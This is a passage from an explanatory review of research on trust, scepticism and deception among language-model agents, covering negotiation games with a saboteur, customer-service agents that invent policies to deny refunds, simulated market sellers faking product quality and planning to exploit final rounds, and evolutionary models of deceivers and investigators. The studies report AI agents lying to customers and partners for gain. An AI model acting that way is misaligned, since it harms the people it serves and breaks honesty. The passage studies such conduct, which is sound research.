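Many refusals would have happened even with perfect trust. In the main version without trust scores, hard bargainers rejected 72% (Gemini) and 81% (Grok) of the offers above their reservation value. With trust scores, agents still refused roughly half of the acceptable offers from partners they trusted. One agent rated its trust in the proposer at 0.97 but held out for a deal worth 92 instead of accepting one worth 77.

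Holding out for a better deal can be reasonable, but it risks gaining nothing. Suppose that agent's reservation value was 65, the middle of the range for honest parties in the main version. Accepting would have gained it 12 points, while waiting could have gained it 27 or nothing. Waiting would therefore gain more on average only if the chance of getting the better deal was above 44%. Without trust scores, honest parties' proposals that were acceptable to all honest parties passed only 9% of the time for Gemini and 11% for Grok, so the chance was probably below 44%.

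A higher trust score does not correct this mistake, because the agent already believes that its partner is honest but misjudges how much more the partner will concede. Grok's guided agents sometimes used trust to judge this, arguing that a trusted partner had offered all it could and that the saboteur would keep blocking. When Gemini's agents cast a deciding rejection, they ignored or set aside their trust scores in 74% to 94% of cases, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok's. This probably explains why Gemini gained so little from guidance.

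The starting level of trust also had little effect on agreement. Sarker and colleagues repeated the main version with Grok, free judgement and guidance, starting every trust score at 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.5. Agents that began with low trust identified the saboteur 14 points more often than those that began with high trust. The low-trust agents reached agreement in 51.5% of games and the high-trust agents in 53.5%, a difference well within the margin of error.

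### Other models and partners who can leave

Instructions to bargain hard affected models differently. Without trust scores, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of games in the main version, and almost none of those deals gave a party less than its reservation value. Its hard bargainers still rejected 58% of acceptable offers, but they settled in time. This left little room for trust scores to raise the agreement rate, so the trust-agreement gap matters mainly for models that hold out too long.

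Each TASMAN game also has only one saboteur, who always aims to prevent a deal. Two saboteurs could block every proposal under the same voting rule, however well the honest parties used their trust. A partner who wanted a deal but lied to get better terms would pose a different problem, because doubting that partner's claims could then help the honest parties more than agreeing quickly.

The honest parties cannot exclude the saboteur either. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, by contrast, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that could drop bad partners. They had 20 agents, built on the older model GPT-4o mini, play a prisoner's dilemma and two other games. The agents rated one another, passed on gossip and decided whom to stay connected to. By the end, they cooperated 85% to 98% of the time, compared with 9% to 19% for agents without the reputation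 system. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those that exploited them. Each agent also kept track of its own reputation, which gave it a reason to behave well, so choosing partners may not explain the whole improvement.

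## When does scepticism protect agents?

Scepticism protects agents best when lies are common, believing one does serious harm, and doubt leads to an easy check of the facts. It protected Ivan, the simulated car buyer, from some of a reckless dealer's lies, and it gives more protection to language-model agents that can look up the truth. In simulated societies, agents that investigate others can even stop everyone from gaining by lying, though the investigators often do worse than the agents they protect.

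### A customer who can look up the rules

A company can profit when its customer-service agent denies customers things they are entitled to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether language-model agents lie in this situation. In one example, a customer is entitled to a refund on their card, and the agent invents a policy about opened packages.

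The researchers wrote 112 cases based on real laws and shop policies, and the customer was in the right in 64 of them. Before each conversation, the agent answered a neutral question about the customer's rights. The researchers looked for lies only where it answered correctly, so that they would not mistake ignorance for deceit. They then gave some agents a private business goal that favoured the company, without telling them to lie, and explicitly told others to deny the claim and give a false reason. Agents with no such goal or instruction made false claims in at most 2.1% of cases.

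Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the customer. Its trust in the agent started at 0.20, 0.50 or 0.85. It could look up the policy and its own record at any level of trust, but its instructions made it more willing to check when trust was low. In nearly all cases, a lie succeeded only if the customer missed it and did not get what they were entitled to.

The table shows averages across the 11 models that lied often enough for a useful comparison. It leaves out seven others, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which almost never lied.

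| Customer's starting trust | Uninstructed lies that succeeded | Uninstructed lies caught | Instructed lies that succeeded | Instructed lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% | 72% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 62% | 6% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 58% | 32% | 43% | 57% |

The agents lied about equally often at every level of trust, in roughly 38% of cases without an instruction and 91% with one. Without an instruction, a trusting customer fell for a lie in about 22% of cases, compared with 7% for the most sceptical customer. With an instruction, the figures were about 39% and 5%. Moderate doubt provided most of this protection, and lowering trust from 0.50 to 0.20 added little.

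The real difference between trusting and sceptical customers is probably larger than the table suggests, because each customer went through 14 cases in a row and adjusted its trust after each one. If a customer with a trust level of 0.85 caught a lie, its trust fell to about 0.37. It then needed about ten ordinary honest cases to get back above 0.60, the level at which it stopped behaving sceptically. Many customers who started out trusting must therefore have been sceptical for part of the series.

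The researchers designed the customer to check less when it trusted more, so the experiment shows how useful those checks were, not how people behave. It also provides little evidence about the harms of doubt. The customer faced no penalty for looking things up, and the success rates cover only cases where the customer was in the right. In the other 48 cases, the agent had good reason to refuse, and a sceptical customer could have wrongly rejected a true answer.

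### What buyers lost in a simulated market

Buyers often cannot check a seller's claim until they have paid. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Sellers chose the quality they produced and the quality they advertised, and the platform fixed the prices.

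| Product | Cost to make | Price | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |

When a seller honestly sells a high-quality product, the buyer and seller each gain $4. If the seller passes off a low-quality product as high quality, the seller gains $6 and the buyer loses $4.

Buyers could see sellers' ratings, but they had more than enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did. Over ten rounds they bought 357 items on average, of which about 46 were fakes in this sense. The fakes cost them about $183, but their other purchases left them $776 ahead overall.

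In another version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with a warrant, a deposit of $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false. Fakes fell to 14 out of about 462 sales, and buyers' total gain rose to $1,485. Only about $127 of that increase came from fewer fakes, and most of the rest came from sellers making more high-quality goods. Sellers' profits also rose, from $1,234 to $1,625. Warrants worked less well when sellers received messages about a price war, with about 8 fakes per run compared with 10 in a market without warrants.

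Without warrants, doubt would have reduced the gains from trade. Lei and colleagues work out what perfectly calculating buyers would do if a bad rating were the worst penalty sellers faced. These buyers would assume that every claim of high quality was false and buy only goods advertised as low quality, so sellers would stop making anything better. Nobody would be defrauded, but each sale would create a total gain of $2 instead of $8. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using the market for used cars.

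The simulated sellers were more honest than the theory predicts. The published totals imply that roughly four in five claims of high quality were true even without warrants. A buyer who believed all of them would have gained about $2.60 per item on average. Refusing them all would have been better only if fewer than half had been true.

### A society of contributors and deceivers

The market simulation lasted only ten rounds. Over a longer period, agents can copy whatever works for others, and deception may spread. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated this with a public goods game among 100 agents.

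In this game, each agent in a small group can contribute 1 to a pool, which is tripled and shared equally among the participants. If everyone contributes, each gets back 3. An agent that contributes nothing still gets a share, so every agent is tempted to let the others contribute. The pool represents shared knowledge. Defectors openly contribute nothing, while deceivers pretend to contribute but supply false information. Agents can also stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff.

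Agents occasionally compare their payoff with another agent's. If the other agent did better, they always adopt its strategy under strong imitation, but sometimes don't under weaker imitation. Agents also occasionally try a strategy at random. Each simulation began with everyone defecting and ran for 100,000 games.

The table shows the average share of agents who contributed, including punishers and investigators. The free riders are the defectors and deceivers, and the remaining agents stayed out.

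| Society | Contributors, weaker imitation | Contributors, strong imitation | Free riders, strong imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers of defectors, no deceivers | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| The same punishers, with deceivers | 19% | 20% | 62% |
| Deceivers, with separate punishers and investigators | 19–20% | 19–20% | 59–60% |
| Deceivers, with investigators who also fund a central punishment system | 14% | 13% | 60% |
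| Deceivers, with investigators who also punish defectors one by one | 28% | 77% | 16% |

Deceivers destroyed cooperation because the punishers could not see what the deceivers were doing. The only agents who restored it were investigators who also punished defectors individually, and they did so only when imitation was strong.

The model penalises deception in two ways. Deceivers need more effort when they have more agents to fool and when distrust is higher, and each investigator adds to the risk of exposure. Deceivers' skill reduces both penalties, which vanish as skill approaches its maximum. Deception then becomes evolutionarily stable, meaning no other strategy can displace it, even when investigators are present.

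General distrust alone was too weak to stop deception. At the skill level in the main simulations, the formulas imply that general distrust makes a deceiver lose at most about 0.5 per game, while an honest contributor gives up 1. The model also measures trust as the share of agents who do not openly defect, so deceivers count as trustworthy. Trust is therefore at its maximum in any society of only contributors and deceivers, however many of them are deceivers.

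An agent can learn from bad experiences to avoid a known deceiver, but this does not protect agents against a deceiver who keeps moving on to new partners. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) report in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* that a 2024 paper by Sarkadi found that cooperation recovers lastingly only if agents consider the possibility of deception when deciding how far to trust new partners.

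Sarkadi and colleagues warned in 2021 against simply making agents more suspicious. They cite Shakespeare's Othello, who suspects his wife Desdemona of infidelity. His disbelief makes her desperate, and he takes her desperation as proof of guilt, although an innocent person would also be desperate.

### Thinking one step further than the liar

Investigators also have to anticipate how deceivers will try to avoid discovery. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* studies this with the Evolutionary Deception Game, in which deceivers and investigators differ in how deeply they reason about other minds. Investigators dominate only if they reason one level deeper than deceivers. This produces a cycle in which, when one side succeeds, the other benefits from reasoning more deeply. Which strategy dominates also depends on how quickly agents copy one another and the size of the population.

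A used-car sale could follow the same pattern. A dealer hides a brake fault, and a buyer who thinks about what the dealer might want to hide asks for a mechanic's report. A dealer who foresees this has a friendly garage write the report. The buyer then has to foresee that and choose the mechanic herself.

An agent can sometimes avoid this race by using the anomaly checks developed by Alon and colleagues, which let it notice that something is wrong without working out the deceiver's plan. Song and colleagues add that this defence works only against deceivers who care about their own payoff. They think deterrence is probably impossible if a deceiver will accept a loss to leave its target worse off.

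The effort of reasoning may also limit the race to outwit others. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) models agents who need more resources to be more sophisticated and can completely deceive anyone less sophisticated. Even so, only efficient outcomes, which waste none of the possible joint gain, can occur in a stable population.

### Honest agents that help liars

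In simulations of 900 agents, Song and colleagues found that adding agents who always tell the truth made a society less honest. These truth-tellers never check what others say. Investigators are also honest, but they give up some of their payoff to check everyone they meet. The table shows what the agent in each row gains or loses, relative to its partner, at the main settings.

| | Meets a deceiver | Meets a truth-teller | Meets an investigator |
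|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver** | 0 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| **Truth-teller** | −0.10 | 0 | +0.25 |
| **Investigator** | +0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

An investigator does worse than a truth-teller because it uses resources on an unnecessary check. The strategies therefore cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Deceivers spread among truth-tellers, investigators spread among deceivers, and truth-tellers replace investigators once few deceivers remain.

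Song and colleagues then added agents that never changed strategy, to which an AI system built for one role might be similar. They varied the number of these fixed agents and measured how the others responded. The table shows where the response was strongest.

| Who interacts with whom | Fixed truth-tellers added | Deceivers among the other agents | Fixed investigators added | Truth-tellers among the other agents |
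|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on a grid | 13% | 85% | 29% | 66% |
| Everyone with everyone | 30% | 70% | 20% | 80% |
| A network with a few highly connected agents | 2% | 89% | 1% | 74% |

Fixed truth-tellers encouraged deception because liars could exploit them indefinitely. Fixed investigators were just as honest but discouraged deception, so the harm came from the truth-tellers' failure to check rather than their honesty. Adding fixed agents beyond these points weakened the response.

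The researchers also tried a penalty for exposed deceivers, which did not end the cycle. However, under their formula a deceiver loses less to an investigator as the penalty rises, from 0.15 with no penalty to 0.03 at the highest penalty they show. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether real penalties would work. The model also assumes that investigators never make mistakes, which favours investigation.

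### When one agent's doubt protects everyone

The payoffs in this game show how doubt can harm the agent that doubts and still help everyone else. Suppose every agent is equally likely to meet every other, and a share *i* of them investigate. Compared with telling the truth, lying gains 0.10 when the partner does not investigate and loses 0.40 when the partner does. Lying is therefore the worse choice when

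0.40*i* > 0.10(1 − *i*), so *i* > 0.20

If more than one agent in five investigates, agents do not benefit from lying, even though the others check nothing. One in five was also the share of fixed investigators that had the strongest effect when every agent interacted with every other.

The investigators have a much weaker incentive. An investigator gets 0.25 more than a truth-teller that doesn't check when the partner is a deceiver, and 0.25 less when the partner is honest, so investigating is better for the agent itself only if more than half of its partners are deceivers. In a society of 70% truth-tellers, 20% investigators and 10% deceivers, a truth-teller averages +0.04 per meeting and an investigator −0.16.

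Scepticism can be what economists call a public good, something people benefit from whether or not they help to provide it. If enough car buyers bring a mechanic, selling unsafe cars stops being profitable, and buyers who never check are safer too. Similarly, in Milgrom's model, buyers who assume the worst about missing information give a salesman a reason to disclose everything.

Even Ivan's kind of scepticism can protect others. Suppose a cautious dealer like Donald cannot tell his buyers apart, so he judges his chance of deceiving them by their average trust. Each buyer believes him only if they trust him at 0.75 or more. If they all trust him at 0.9, he lies about an unsafe car and deceives them all. If half of them trust him at only 0.5, the average is 0.7, so he tells the truth. The trusting buyers believe him and stay safe, but the distrustful ones believe the opposite of what he says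 and buy the car.

Widespread disbelief does not always stop lying, though. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, simulated senders and receivers for several kinds of lie. When lies benefited the sender at the receiver's expense, most senders ended up lying and most receivers ended up not believing them. Disbelief gives senders a reason to be honest only if honest senders do better than liars, and receivers who reject every message treat both alike.

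Checking messages is a public good, and public goods tend to attract too few contributors. *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020) models people who verify messages when rumours are common enough to make it worthwhile. Their checks reduce the number of rumours until further checking isn't worth the effort, so some rumours keep circulating. If checking takes moderate effort, people check only the messages that go against their bias.

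Sharing the results of checks can make this problem worse. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) gives a formula for how often people check when they may learn from one another's findings. Suppose each of two buyers would check with a probability of 0.8 if alone. If each always learns what the other finds, but neither can wait for the other to go first, the probability *p* that each checks becomes

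*p* = 0.8(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.44

The chance that neither buyer checks is then 31%, so each is more likely to stay uninformed than a lone buyer, whose chance is 20%.

A reward for exposing lies can correct this, as the warrants did in the simulated market. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a seller who lies about quality earns 6 − 8*p* on average, compared with 4 for an honest high-quality sale, so lying earns less once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. A challenge costs $1 and wins $8 if the claim is false, so a buyer who thinks the chance of a lie is above one in eight can expect to profit from challenging and no longer has to make a sacrifice to protect others.

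### When doubt pays for the agent itself

Without such a reward, an agent has to weigh the fee for a check against the loss it might prevent. If the agent would otherwise rely on a claim and could lose $4 by doing so, paying $1 for a reliable check is worthwhile only if more than 25% of such claims are false. If it could lose $100, the check is worthwhile if more than 1% are false. If the check is free, as it was for the simulated customer, it is worthwhile whenever there is any real chance of a lie.

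Lies are much more common in some settings than in others. Most information is accurate enough, as Levine (2026) argues in *Automated Trust*, but competition can make deception far more common. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents adapted their strategies while competing with one another. Those based on a Gemini model explicitly chose to deceive in about 80% of turns, and those based on a Qwen model in about 60%. An agent that learned to trust in an honest setting would need a much higher threshold for believing claims among such competitors.

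Repeated dealings can also make a check worthwhile, especially if a lie would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a supplier overcharges by $4 on every order, and that a $1 audit would reveal it. For a single order, the expected loss is only $0.20, so the audit is not worth buying. If the purchaser plans 20 orders and would never notice the overcharging, the expected loss is $4 and the audit is well worth its price. The audit is worth much less if the purchaser would notice after the first order, because he could then leave.

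The prospect of future business can keep a partner honest, but less so as the relationship nears its end. When Lei and colleagues examined the plans of sellers in the market without warrants, they found that every seller intended to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. Even a buyer who had good reason to trust a seller early on should therefore start checking before the final rounds.
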